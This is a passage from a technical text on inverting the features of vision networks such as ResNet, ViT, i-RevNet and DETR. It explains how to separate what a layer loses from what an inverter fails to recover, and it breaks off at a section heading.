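For ResNet-18, swapping in another photograph's features barely changed the output's similarity to the source. The detail in these pictures must therefore come mainly from the Jacobians, and the high pixel cosine is not evidence that the last feature map stores the photograph. ViT-B/32's features have more influence on the output, but the swapped result does not closely resemble either photograph.

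Inversions of single channels suggest the same conclusion. Each channel of ResNet-50's last feature map holds 49 of the map's 100,352 values. Shu inverted four such channels separately, and three of the results had pixel cosines between 0.83 and 0.92. Forty-nine values could encode a coarse thumbnail at best, and the classifier's training does not require a channel to store one.

Shu replies that the method uses the source photograph by design, because it is meant to show what a feature extracts from that particular input. Ordinary inversion is meant to show what the features determine on their own. On this view, resemblance to the source describes the result but does not measure its correctness. Shu also denies that the method simply copies the photograph, because features of zero always give a blank output and different channels give different pictures.

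It is reasonable to separate the two questions, since a researcher studying a classifier usually has the photograph. But the controls rule out only the possibility that the method adds a copy of the photograph regardless of the features. The features could still determine how strongly a picture appears while the Jacobians supply its detail. The deconvnet for the larger-pixel encoder also returns a blank for the code 0, yet its switch alone determines where it places any other code. Even an answer about what a feature extracts from this input has to depend on the feature, and for ResNet-18's full feature map the answer barely does.

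Comparing different features of the same photograph is more informative, because differences between the results can't come from the photograph. Shu inverted the 49 patch vectors of ViT-B/32 one at a time. On average, 42% of the output's magnitude fell within the chosen vector's patch at layer 2. At layer 14, the average was 6.5%, not far above the 2% that an even spread would give. The differences depend on both the chosen vector and its path back to the pixels, so they still don't show what the vector would determine without the photograph.

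### Whether the new method escapes the older criticism

The proof by Nie and colleagues does not directly cover Shu's method. Shu uses the true gradient, which gave only noise in Nie and colleagues' random networks. However, they started the gradient from one class score, while Shu starts it from a whole layer of activations.

That difference matters even in a single rectified layer with very many random filters. Applying Jᵀ to the layer's own activations gives back each image patch up to a constant factor. Now suppose that J still comes from the original patch, but the activations come from a patch of another photograph that is orthogonal to the original and has the same norm. Averaged over Gaussian filters, the result is a mixture of the new patch and the original in the ratio 0.25 to 0.16. An untrained layer can therefore add much of the source image to a reconstruction from features that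 contain none of it.

Shu cites earlier findings that some visualisations look similar after researchers randomise the network, and agrees that a sharp picture is not sufficient evidence. In one of Shu's controls, correction matrices fitted to one trained network fail on another. This shows that the matrices depend on the network's weights, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because matrices fitted to a random network would presumably depend on its weights too. A better test would fit new matrices to an untrained network and compare its pictures with those from the trained one. If they were equally detailed, the detail would not be evidence of anything the network had learned.

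## How much of a reconstruction error belongs to the representation?

An untrained network is one of several controls that help separate what a layer has lost from what an inverter has failed to recover. Under squared error, both quantities have exact definitions, but nobody can measure either directly for a real encoder, so the controls give bounds and estimates.

### Splitting the squared error

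The split already derived for a single pixel also holds for whole images, once it is added up over the pixels and averaged over the data. With f for the features of an image x, G(f) for the inverter's output and m(f) for the posterior mean, it is

E‖x − G(f)‖² = E‖x − m(f)‖² + E‖m(f) − G(f)‖².

The first term on the right, the variance of the images that share the same features, is the representation loss. The second is the inverter error. *How many samples are needed to reliably approximate the best linear estimator* (2021) states the same identity for estimation problems in general.

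In the toy data, (3,1) and (1,3) are equally common and both have the code 4. An inverter that returns (2.5,2.5) is off by 0.5 on one pixel and 1.5 on the other, whichever image was the original, so its squared error is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. The posterior mean (2,2) has a squared error of 2, which is the loss due to the representation. The remaining 0.5 is the squared distance from (2.5,2.5) to (2,2), and a better inverter would remove it.

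The split also applies to decoders that return random samples, such as the exact sampler, whose total error is twice the minimum. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024) proves that the total stays the same if a decoder first computes the posterior mean and then samples from the images that share it. Averaging samples does reduce the error. According to *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems* (2022), the average of P exact samples has (P+1)/P times the minimum error. In the toy data, one sample has an error of 4, the average of two has 3, and the average of ten has 2.2. So if averaging many samples from a generative decoder doesn't roughly halve the error, the decoder isn't sampling exactly. For example, a decoder that always returns (3,1) has an error of 4 no matter how many samples are averaged.

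### What measured errors can bound

An inverter's own error can't be negative, so its total error is an upper bound on the representation loss. A bad inverter gives a useless bound, as with the flat-colour images that *Readout Representation* obtained from CLIP. The representation loss is the same for all inverters of the same features, so the difference between two inverters' total errors is a lower bound on the worse inverter's own error.

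For AlexNet's fc6 layer, the image error was 80% with pixel optimisation, 51% with the 2015 inverse network and 46% with a larger network. These errors are distances, and only their squares, roughly 0.64, 0.26 and 0.21, can be split into error from the inversion method and error from information the representation lost. Since the larger network reached 0.21 from the same features, at least two thirds of the squared error with pixel optimisation comes from the method, as does nearly a fifth with the 2015 network. The comparison can't show how much of the remaining 0.21 comes from lost information.

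Both bounds apply to averages over images the inverter did not train on. On a single image, the error can be lower than the loss, so a few accurate reconstructions don't bound the loss. In the toy data, an inverter that returns (2.5,1.5) has an error of 0.5 when the original is (3,1) but 4.5 when it is (1,3).

### The loss depends on the images

If a share p of the toy images are (3,1), each pixel has a variance of 4p(1 − p), and the loss is 8p(1 − p). The loss is 2 when p = 0.5, 0.72 when p = 0.9, and zero when every image is (3,1), although the encoder is the same in all three cases. A claim that a layer loses half of the pixel variance is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set of images.

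Mixing two sets of images never brings the loss below the weighted average of their separate losses. *Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (2010) proves this for signals with added noise, and the argument also works for encoders. An inverter that knew which set an image came from could use the posterior mean for that set, and it can't be more accurate without that knowledge. A collection containing only (3,1) and one containing only (1,3) each have a loss of zero, but an even mixture has a loss of 2. Similarly, a layer may lose little on a collection of faces and much more on varied photographs.

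### Detail that is present but out of reach

An encoder can give every image different features and still make some details impractical to recover. Suppose it keeps the left pixel of a two-pixel image and multiplies the right one by 0.001. The image (3, 1) then has the features (3, 0.001), and dividing the second feature by 0.001 recovers the right pixel exactly. If noise adds 0.01 to that feature, the same division returns 11 instead of 1, an error of 10 in the image.

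The factor 0.001 is one of this encoder's *singular values*, which measure how strongly the features respond to small changes to the image in different directions. Inverting the encoder means dividing by these values. If some of them are far smaller than others, the inversion is *ill-conditioned*.

An inverter can avoid the extreme value of 11 by allowing for the noise, but it still can't recover the pixel accurately. If the pixel and the noise are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for the pixel and a standard deviation of 0.01 for the noise, the best possible estimate recovers about 1% of the pixel's variance. The representation loss for this pixel therefore rises from zero with exact features to about 99% of its variance with noisy ones.

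Rounding alone introduces some noise into any network. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) studies its effect on networks that have an exact mathematical inverse. In the paper's bound, the image error is at most the feature error times the inverse's Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which the inverse can stretch a difference), plus the rounding error of the inverse computation.

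Glow, an invertible generative network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, reconstructed CIFAR-10 images with a mean error of 0.00006. On three other image collections, between 25% and 39% of its reconstructions contained infinite values, and on random noise all of them did. This can happen in blocks that multiply some values by a factor computed from the others, because the inverse divides by that factor, which can be close to zero. Blocks that only add have a fixed limit on how much their inverse can amplify an error.

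### A classifier with an exact inverse

The i-RevNet by Jacobsen and colleagues uses additive blocks. Each block splits its values into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F is a small convolutional network. The inverse computes F(b) from b and subtracts it, so F doesn't need to be invertible. The i-RevNet replaces pooling with a step that moves values from neighbouring positions into extra channels, which discards nothing.

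When Jacobsen and colleagues ran ImageNet validation images forwards and backwards through an i-RevNet, the relative error averaged 0.000003, close to the rounding error. The representation loss before the final averaging and projection is therefore practically zero. If a pixel search or a trained decoder returned a blurred picture from the features at that stage, all of its error would be inverter error, so an i-RevNet could serve as a strict test of an inverter.

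Inverting these features would be a difficult test for a learned decoder, because the inversion is ill-conditioned. For a typical image, the 10,000 largest of about 150,000 singular values accounted for 97% of the sum of all the squared singular values. Changing the image in most directions therefore hardly changes the features, and a decoder that learns from examples would have to detect very small differences in them. The exact inverse still works because it undoes one block at a time, using the known weights and almost exact features.

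The i-RevNet shows that a network need not discard information about the image to make classes easier to separate. Simple classifiers trained on successive layers improved with depth in both the i-RevNet and an ordinary ResNet. The i-RevNet can't be used to measure how much the ResNet loses, because the two networks have different architectures and weights.

### Information relative to a decoder

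An encoder can also store a detail in a form that a given decoder can't read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages. In Shannon's information theory, an encrypted message carries as much information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To anyone else it is almost useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set V of permitted predictors. Applied to an image x and its features f, the definition is

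I_V(f → x) = H_V(x) − H_V(x | f).

H_V(x) is the lowest average surprise that a predictor in V can achieve without the features, and H_V(x | f) is the lowest with them. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the true image. If V contains every possible predictor, I_V is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a suitable fixed amount of Gaussian uncertainty, I_V is the total variance of x times R², the share of that variance which linear regression explains. Decryption increases I_V, whereas no computation can increase Shannon's mutual information.

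Suppose an encoder replaces the brightness levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, all equally common, with the codes 1, 3, 0 and 2. Each level has its own code, so the representation loss is zero, and a table with four entries inverts the encoder. But the codes have no linear correlation with the levels, so the best linear decoder always returns 1.5 and has an R² of zero. Its mean squared error is 1.25, all of it inverter error.

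A measured R² depends on the family of decoders used to reconstruct the input. Enlarging that family cannot lower the best achievable R² and may raise it, so researchers test whether a larger decoder recovers more of the input.

### Larger decoders

*Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) compares decoders with about 85, 300 and 450 million parameters, keeping the rest of the system the same. PSNR, which rises by 10 dB when the mean squared error falls to a tenth, was 27.6, 29.3 and 29.7 dB. The largest decoder's squared error was about 38% lower than the smallest's. If all three received the same features, at least that share of the smallest decoder's error came from the decoder rather than from information missing from the features.

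*DINO-Tok* (2025) reports a much smaller gain from enlarging the decoder, using a frozen encoder from the DINO family. Increasing the decoder from 125 to 268 million parameters raised PSNR only from 19.44 to 19.56, which reduced the squared error by less than 3%. A decoder with 125 million parameters reached 25.07 when it also received features from other layers. *DINO-Tok* concludes that the high-level features lack the fine detail. The second result makes this more plausible, because it shows that a decoder of this size can produce accurate images when the detail is easy to extract from the features it receives.

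If larger decoders stop reducing the error, it can also mean that this kind of decoder has reached its limit. If four evenly spaced brightness levels are coded, in order, as 1, 3, 0 and 2, adding linear layers to a linear decoder would leave R² at zero, although the codes determine the brightness exactly. The training method matters too. *DINO-Tok* reports a worse rFID (the FID between reconstructions and originals) for its high-level features than for SD-VAE, Stable Diffusion's image autoencoder (1.84 against 0.87). *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) reports better rFID than SD-VAE from frozen encoders, including DINOv2. The two works differ in more than the decoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

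The second work also found that rFID was stable across three sizes of DINOv2, and took this as evidence that even small encoders keep enough low-level detail. But rFID doesn't compare each reconstruction with its own original, so a decoder with a good prior could produce the same result. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) found low-level detail in frozen encoders by combining their last several layers, which doesn't show that the last layer has the detail on its own.

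### Encoders with random weights

A layer may lose detail because of its architecture, for example through pooling, or because of its learned weights. A copy with random weights has the same architecture, so comparing the two can help separate these causes. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) found that reconstructions from random networks were statistically better than those from trained networks with the same architecture.

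He, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, trained decoders with a squared-error loss for random and pretrained versions of VGG16 and AlexNet. Reconstruction error grew slowly with depth for the random VGG16 and steeply for the pretrained one. At AlexNet's third convolutional layer, the difference between the random and pretrained versions was very small.

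The random VGG16 is evidence that the architecture doesn't force a large loss. Even the fifth group of convolutional layers outputs 115,200 numbers for an image of 154,587 numbers, and the earlier groups output more numbers than the image contains. However, comparing the random and pretrained networks doesn't prove that the pretrained one discarded the missing detail. Kun He and colleagues point out that pretraining may also have made the features harder to decode. They trained each decoder for at most 200,000 steps, and the decoders for pretrained features converged more slowly, so unfinished decoder training may explain some of the gap.

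### Encoders trained together with the decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox compared the error of their inverters for the fixed AlexNet with that of their autoencoders. They took the gap as an estimate of how much image information AlexNet loses because its training doesn't reward reconstruction. But the gap can include inverter error, because joint training lets an autoencoder's encoder adopt a code that suits its decoder. In the brightness example, joint training with a linear decoder could replace the codes 1, 3, 0 and 2 with 0, 1, 2 and 3. The error would fall from 1.25 to zero, even though the original codes had lost no information.

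A jointly trained autoencoder may not reach the lowest possible error. Its training can stop early, and its decoder can be too weak, as the high error at AlexNet's first layer suggests. That layer's filters move four pixels at a time, which also contributed to the error. The autoencoders had much lower errors without this spacing.

### Recovering each layer's own input

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, combined several controls in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they trained a decoder to take the layer's output at one position and recover the patch of the layer's input that its filters read there. The target is this patch rather than the original photograph, so it excludes detail that earlier layers have already lost.

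The score, called *recoverability*, is R² = 1 − MSE/variance on new patches. The data consist of one patch from each of 40,000 training and 8,000 validation images. The main decoder is linear and has an exact least-squares solution, so unfinished training can't add to its error.

In seven of the nine networks, recoverability was close to 1.0 in the first layer with filters larger than one pixel, but only 0.1 to 0.4 in the last such layer. *Effective compression* predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. It is the number of principal components that cover 98% of the patches' variance, divided by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet-50 each turn 1,152 input values into 128 outputs, but their recoverability is 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Their effective compression is 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, so the layer with the highest recoverability receives patches that vary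 in about half as many directions as the others.

Recoverability also depends on the images. In the last layer of VGG16, it was 0.98 when the network was trained and tested on CIFAR-10, and 0.75 on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. Averaged over all layers, the difference was 0.124 with the pretrained weights and 0.123 when random weights replaced those of the layer under test. The difference therefore seems to come from the patches each layer receives rather than from the layer's own weights.

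Even when recoverability for patches is low, the whole feature map may still contain the detail, because neighbouring patches overlap and the surrounding outputs may contain what one output lacks. In a layer with three-by-three filters and 128 channels in and out, each patch has nine times as many values as its output, but if the layer keeps the resolution, the whole output map has as many values as the whole input map. The recoverability scores also don't add up to a score for the photograph, because the small share of variance that one layer loses may contain a visible detail.

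#### Trained and random weights

Besides the nine ImageNet networks, Spiridonov and colleagues tested four trained on CIFAR. In 10 of the 13, average recoverability was lower with pretrained weights than with random ones. The average difference (pretrained minus random) ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Pretrained AlexNet had almost no deficit in the whole-image comparison by He and colleagues, so the result can depend on the target and the decoder.

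They also gave random weights one property of the trained weights at a time. Using the trained singular vectors, which determine the directions the layer responds to, raised average recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Using the trained singular values lowered it in all 13, as did matching how often each channel is active. In ResNet-50, these three effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the overall difference was −0.003. Training can therefore have several opposing effects even when the overall difference is near zero.

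Encoders trained together with the decoder scored higher than pretrained and random encoders in nearly every layer. Layers of the same width could therefore have kept more of their input in a form that the linear decoder can use.

#### Wider decoders and shuffled targets

To test the decoder, Spiridonov and colleagues added a small nonlinear network to it, up to 16 times as wide as the layer's output. They tried this on 20 layers with each of the three kinds of encoder, giving 60 combinations. They had decided beforehand that the score should change by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of the combinations when the width rose from 4 to 16 times, but only 63% met this criterion. All the failures were in layers with an effective compression of 1 or more, so the scores for such layers are lower bounds on what a better decoder could recover. The sign of the difference between pretrained and random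 weights was more stable and stayed the same in 18 of 20 layers. They treat differences below about 0.01, including the average difference for ResNet-50, as too small to separate from the choice of decoder.

As a control, decoders were also trained on *shuffled targets*, which pair each output with the wrong patch, to measure how well a decoder can score when the features carry no information about the target. At least 90% of the combinations were required to score below 0.1, but only 58% did. The average score was 0.107 at 4 times the width and 0.124 at 16 times.

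Spiridonov and colleagues interpret these scores as memorisation, but memorising random pairs shouldn't help with new patches. When the pairs are random, the best output is the average patch, which has an R² of zero if the variance is measured around it. They may have measured the variance around a single average for all channels, which would give even the average patch a positive score. Whatever the cause, a recoverability of 0.1 in a deep layer is weak evidence that the decoder recovered anything. A shuffled score of zero would rule out this kind of false success, but it wouldn't show whether a better decoder could recover more.

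#### Comparison with exact information

Spiridonov and colleagues also compared recoverability with Shannon information in cases simple enough to compute both. They used black-and-white patches of three by three pixels, which have at most 512 patterns. They added noise to the encoder's output because otherwise almost any encoder with real-valued outputs would give each pattern its own code and lose nothing. They took pairs of encoders that differed in information by more than 0.1 bit and checked how often the one with more information also had higher recoverability.

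| Encoders compared | Linear decoder | Linear plus small network | Best possible decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reconstruct, random | 98.6% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Low-rank, random | 85.4% | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| Orthogonal, random | 75.0% | 83.6% | 91.4% |
| Trained on a labelling task, random | 67.8% | 76.6% | 90.1% |

The last row is the closest to comparing a pretrained classifier with a random one. In that row, the linear decoder selected the wrong encoder in almost a third of the pairs.

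Even with the best possible decoder, R² and Shannon information sometimes rank filters differently, because R² gives most weight to the directions in which the patches vary most. Shannon information also counts low-variance directions, as long as they stand out from the noise. Spiridonov and colleagues modelled the inputs of four ResNet-18 layers as Gaussian, which let them compute both measures exactly. In the three layers after the first, the pretrained filters carried less information than random ones at every noise level, but in two of those layers they had higher recoverability when the noise was low. Trained weights can therefore reduce the squared error in reconstructing a layer's input while discarding more of its low-variance detail.

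## Does an object detector store prototypes, or does its inverter supply them?

In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2026) split the inverter into modules to make inversion much more efficient. They applied this method to DETR, an object detector, and ViT, a vision transformer that classifies images, and interpreted the reconstructed images qualitatively. This interpretation depends on knowing which details come from the network and which come from the inverter.

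Suppose a researcher inverts DETR's features for a photograph of a blue stop sign and gets a picture of a red one. The blue sign may have activated a red prototype stored in DETR. But DETR may instead have lost the blue, and the inverter may have added red because it learned from ordinary photographs that stop signs are red.

### What DETR's training rewards

An object detector returns a list of the objects in a photograph, with a class and a bounding box for each. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, built DETR (short for "detection transformer") from three main stages:

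1. The *backbone*, a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors.
2. The *transformer encoder* shortens each vector and mixes information between all the grid positions through attention. (It is only one stage of DETR, whereas "encoder" on its own still means the whole network up to the chosen layer.)
3. The *decoder* starts from a fixed number of learned vectors called object queries and adds information from the grid to each of them. Small prediction networks then turn each result into a class and a box, or into the answer "no object".

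The standard model has 100 queries and uses vectors of 256 numbers after the backbone. For a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, the stages have these sizes:

| Stage | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 640 × 480 × 3 | 921,600 |
| Backbone | 20 × 15 × 2,048 | 614,400 |
| Transformer encoder | 20 × 15 × 256 | 76,800 |
| Decoder | 100 × 256 | 25,600 |

During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with one prediction to minimise the total mismatch. The loss then penalises wrong classes and badly placed boxes. The training photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with about seven labelled objects per image, so on average about 93 of the 100 predictions should be "no object".

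The decoder's output must contain the class, position and size of every object that DETR detects correctly. The loss rewards DETR for keeping an object's colour or the background only where they help to identify the class, as colour might with oranges and apples. Carion and colleagues describe resizing and cropping the training photographs but not changing their colours, so if DETR ignores colour, that is probably because the task rarely needs it.

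The prototypes in reconstructions could come from the inverter rather than the detector. An inverter trained on photographs would draw a red octagon in the right place even if it received only the words "stop sign" and a bounding box. The features therefore need to carry very little information for a reconstruction to show a typical object.

### What ViT keeps, and why its first step is hard to undo

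ViT has no such bottleneck. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image into square patches, multiply the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix E, and add a vector that depends on the patch's position. All later layers keep the same number of vectors at the same length. ViT-B/16, the base model with 16-pixel patches, turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 vectors of 768 numbers. Not counting the class embedding, every layer therefore has 150,528 numbers, exactly as many as the image.

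ViT also adds the output of each attention step and each small network to that step's input instead of replacing it. Colour can therefore pass from layer to layer even if no later computation uses it, although later steps can add values that cancel it.

The patch embedding looks easy to invert. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values, and E turns them into 768 numbers, so E is a square matrix. If p is the patch, q the position vector and z the result, then

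z = pE + q, and p = (z − q)E⁻¹.

But this inverse can be ill-conditioned, like the inverse of the i-RevNet's features. If the largest singular value of E is 1,000 times the smallest, a 0.1% error in the embedding can become an error as large as the patch itself. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the main components of the learned filters look like a small set of basic patterns for describing a patch, which is consistent with the other patterns having less influence.

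The exact inverse receives only an estimate of the embedding when it comes at the end of a chain of learned modules, so even small errors in that estimate may appear as strong noise. A learned inverse can avoid this by largely ignoring the weak directions and returning their average values. The result is smoother, but the missing detail counts as inverter error because an invertible E preserves all of it.

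The average colour of a patch is probably relatively easy to recover, because it varies a lot between photographs and can help a network recognise images. A ViT reconstruction could therefore keep an object's unusual colour while losing its fine texture.

### One inverse module per stage

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate inverter for each layer of AlexNet, and each one had to learn the whole way back to the pixels. This becomes expensive for large networks. Rathjens and colleagues instead train one inverse module per stage. For DETR's three stages, such a chain works as follows:

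1. The inverse decoder estimates the transformer encoder's output from the decoder's output.
2. The inverse encoder estimates the backbone's features from the transformer encoder's output.
3. The inverse backbone estimates the photograph from the backbone's features.

Each module is trained separately to undo its own stage. The modules run in sequence to invert the decoder's output. Inverting the transformer encoder's output uses the same sequence without the inverse decoder.

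The modular method needs fewer networks, and the difference grows with the number of stages. If each stage needs its own inverter back to the pixels, three stages take 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 module-sized networks, while the modular method takes three. With twelve stages, the totals are 78 and 12.

Sharing modules also makes reconstructions from different stages easier to compare, because differences between them can't come from separately trained image generators. But a reconstruction from a deeper stage passes through more inverse modules and accumulates more of their errors. Some of the detail that seems to disappear with depth may therefore be lost during inversion rather than in the detector.

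### How errors build up along the chain

A module can amplify the errors it receives. Suppose each of the three modules doubles any error in its input and adds an error of 0.1. The inverse decoder's output is off by 0.1, the inverse encoder's output can be off by 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the final image can be off by 2 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.7. All three modules would look equally good if a researcher tested them one at a time.

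The modules also receive inputs that differ from those they were trained on. The inverse backbone learned from features of real photographs, but in the chain it receives the inverse encoder's estimates. These tend to be averages, and an average of several feature maps may not match the features of any photograph. When it doesn't, training biases the inverse backbone's output towards images like those it learned to reconstruct.

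Even perfect modules can make an imperfect chain. Let x be the image, f₁ the backbone's features and f₂ the features of a later stage. Since f₂ depends on the image only through f₁, the posterior mean is

E[x | f₂] = E[ E[x | f₁] | f₂ ].

This means reconstructing an image from every f₁ that is compatible with f₂, and then averaging the images. If the chain's modules minimise squared error, the chain instead averages the compatible f₁ first and then reconstructs one image from that average. The two results are certain to agree only if the last module is linear.

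Suppose an image has a single pixel that is 0, 1 or 4 with equal probability. The backbone outputs the square root of the pixel, so its features are 0, 1 or 2. A later stage discards everything. The best inverse of that stage returns the average feature, 1, and the exact inverse of the backbone squares it, which gives a pixel of 1. An end-to-end inverter, which learns the whole path from features to image, returns the average pixel, 1.67.

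The chain has a mean squared error of 3.33, compared with 2.89 for the end-to-end inverter, even though both of the chain's modules are as good as they can be. Both inverters receive the same features, so any extra squared error in the chain is inverter error. But the chain returns a brightness of 1, which occurs in the data, while the end-to-end inverter returns 1.67, which does not. A chain can therefore return more realistic images than an end-to-end inverter despite having a higher MSE.

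Averaging features before reconstructing the image could also produce something like a prototype. If the inverse decoder averages over everything a stop sign might look like, and the inverse backbone turns that average into a clear image, the result may be a typical stop sign that neither DETR nor any single module had stored.

### A lost colour and a replacement colour

The prototype idea combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that DETR's features retain little or none of the object's actual colour, and the second is that they contain the typical colour instead. If the inverter reconstructs a blue stop sign as red, the missing blue may be evidence for the first claim, but the red is hardly evidence for the second, because the inverter could have supplied it.

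The missing blue is not conclusive either. Suppose 99% of the stop signs in the inverter's training data are red and 1% are blue, and a blue sign is nine times as likely as a red one to produce a particular set of features. Given those features, the odds of blue to red are 9 × 1 to 99, or 1 to 11, so the probability that the sign is blue is only about 8%. An inverter that minimises squared error returns a mixture that is 92% red, even though the features are clear evidence for blue.

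If the training data had equal numbers of red and blue signs, the same features would give blue a probability of 90%, and the reconstruction would be mostly blue. The inverter can therefore produce the typical colour even when the encoder has kept some information about the real one.

ViT would be a useful comparison, because inverse modules trained on the same photographs learn typical colours there too. If ViT's reconstructions kept the sign blue, as AlexNet's kept the apple blue, a prior for typical colours would not be enough to explain a red sign from DETR. The colour information in DETR's features would also have to be weak or hard for the inverter to recover. That would be evidence of a real difference between DETR and ViT, but it wouldn't settle whether DETR had discarded the colour or only stored it in a form that its inverse modules recover poorly, since the two networks need different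 modules and DETR's decoder leaves far fewer numbers to invert.

### Changing the inverter

A researcher could test whether the red sign depends on the loss by training more inverse backbones with SSIM or LPIPS. Squared error is a plausible cause because it makes an inverter return averages, which favour common colours.

But this would leave the rest of the chain unchanged. If the inverse decoder or inverse encoder has already replaced the features of a blue sign with those of an average one, no loss on the last module can recover the blue. Inverse backbones also learn what objects usually look like, whichever loss they are trained with. In the example with 8% blue, an inverter that returned the most likely colour would return pure red, which is even more typical than the squared-error mixture.

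These losses also do not always penalise colour errors. SSIM computed on brightness alone, for example, would not register a change of hue. Agreement between the three losses would show that squared error is not the only cause, but it would not rule out a prior that all three share.

Joint fine-tuning would train the modules together after their separate training, so that each could adapt to the imperfect output of the one before it. This could reduce the amplification of errors along the chain and the mismatch between real and estimated features. If the colours stay typical after fine-tuning, errors between the modules become a less likely explanation. But the modules would still learn their prior from the photographs, so fine-tuning on more photographs with red stop signs would not train them to draw blue ones.

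### Replacing tokens with noise

A more direct test of whether the inverter invents content is to replace some of the tokens, the feature vectors at individual positions, with noise. If the inverse backbone fills those positions with plausible content, it can draw something convincing where a token contains no information about the image.

The inverse backbone could be recovering some of this content from the surrounding tokens, which still hold real features, and supplying the rest itself. If a random fifth of the tokens are noise, for example, a token away from the border has on average 6.4 intact neighbours out of eight. Each of DETR's backbone vectors represents a square of 32 by 32 pixels but responds to a much larger region, so the neighbours may hold information about part of what the missing token covered.

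Either way, a plausible patch in such an inverter's reconstruction would not be evidence that the token at that position described that patch. The same ability could explain why a recoloured object is reconstructed in a typical colour. If the tokens inside the object give little usable information about its hue, the inverse backbone can produce one that suits the shape and the surroundings.

A *local* inverse backbone would limit this, because it would draw each part of the image from nearby features only. Comparing it with an ordinary one would show how much of a picture depends on wider context in the last module. The local one would still have a prior, though, since it can learn that a token from the middle of a stop sign usually belongs to a red patch. And DETR's transformer encoder mixes information between all positions, so even a single token may carry context from the whole photograph.

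### Changing the encoder

A contrast between DETR's and ViT's reconstructions would have several possible explanations, because the networks differ in many ways. DETR detects objects and starts with a convolutional ResNet, while ViT classifies whole images and starts with a linear patch embedding. They also differ in training data and in the number of values they keep. Inverting networks with other combinations of task and backbone would help to separate these causes.

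Such comparisons can suggest that the task causes the effect, if typical colours appear in detectors with any backbone, or that the backbone does, if they appear only with a ResNet. However, the inverse modules have to change with the encoder, so each comparison again changes both the network and the inverter. A consistent pattern over several combinations would be more convincing than any single pair, because the inverse modules are less likely to have failed in the same way each time.

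Measuring the networks' accuracy on recoloured images doesn't require the inverter. If DETR still detects a blue stop sign, its prediction doesn't depend much on the usual colour. The features may have lost the colour, but this result doesn't prove it. DETR computes the class scores from each decoder vector with one linear layer. The vector has 256 numbers and there are fewer than 100 scores, so the vector can change in more than 150 independent directions without affecting any score. The object's colour could be stored in those directions.

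A fall in accuracy would prove that recolouring changes the features, since the predictions depend only on them. The features would then contain some trace of the change, even if every reconstruction showed a typical colour.

### Separating the detector from the inverter's training data

Even if these tests indicated that DETR really loses colour, they would not show where the replacement colour comes from. DETR may discard the original colour, and the inverter may then fill in a typical one learned from its training photographs. This would explain why the original colour disappears and why the new one is typical rather than random, without requiring DETR to store a red stop sign anywhere.

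A stronger test would be to train new inverse modules on photographs in which the objects have random colours. An inverter trained this way wouldn't learn that stop signs are usually red. If it reconstructed a blue stop sign as blue, DETR's features must have contained the colour, and the earlier red came from the old inverter's prior. If it returned grey or a mixture of colours, that would be good evidence that the features had lost the hue, or at least that this kind of inverter couldn't extract it. If it still returned red, that would be a reason to suspect that DETR's features for a blue sign resemble those for a red one in particular.

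Even this last result would need careful interpretation. The features of a blue sign could be close to those of a red one simply because DETR's training photographs contain few signs that aren't red. Whether that counts as "storing a prototype" depends on the definition, but the similarity would at least be a property of the detector.

### Tracing the detector's mistakes

Reconstructions might also help explain why DETR misses some objects and reports others that aren't there. Here too, a researcher has to separate the detector's failures from the inverter's.

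Both the detector and the inverter are likely to lose small objects. Carion and colleagues reported that DETR was worse than a competing detector on small objects, and blurred or inaccurate reconstructions tend to lose them too. An object that DETR misses could therefore be absent from the reconstruction for a different reason.

The missed objects could be compared with correctly detected objects of similar size and class. Suppose 90% of the missed objects were absent from the reconstructions. That would be strong evidence of a link if only 10% of the detected objects were also absent, but weak evidence about DETR if 80% were. It would also help if the person judging the reconstructions didn't know which objects DETR had missed, since it is easier to find an explanation for a known error.

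When DETR reports a dog where there is none, its decoder's output must contain the class "dog" and a box, because the prediction networks compute both from that output. An inverter that draws a dog in that box therefore only illustrates the wrong prediction. Reconstructions from earlier stages are more useful for finding where the mistake began. If a dog-like shape already appears in the inversion of the backbone's features, the mistake may have started there, and the researcher can check by changing that part of the photograph and running the detector again.

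## Does an image that reproduces the features count as a correct inversion?

In the *re-encoding test*, a researcher runs a reconstruction through the encoder and measures the re-encoding error, which is the distance between the resulting features and the target features. A small error means the encoder produces nearly the same features for the reconstruction as for the original, but the two images may still look nothing alike. If the target features are inaccurate, even a near-perfect copy of the original can fail the test.

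### Making the distance readable

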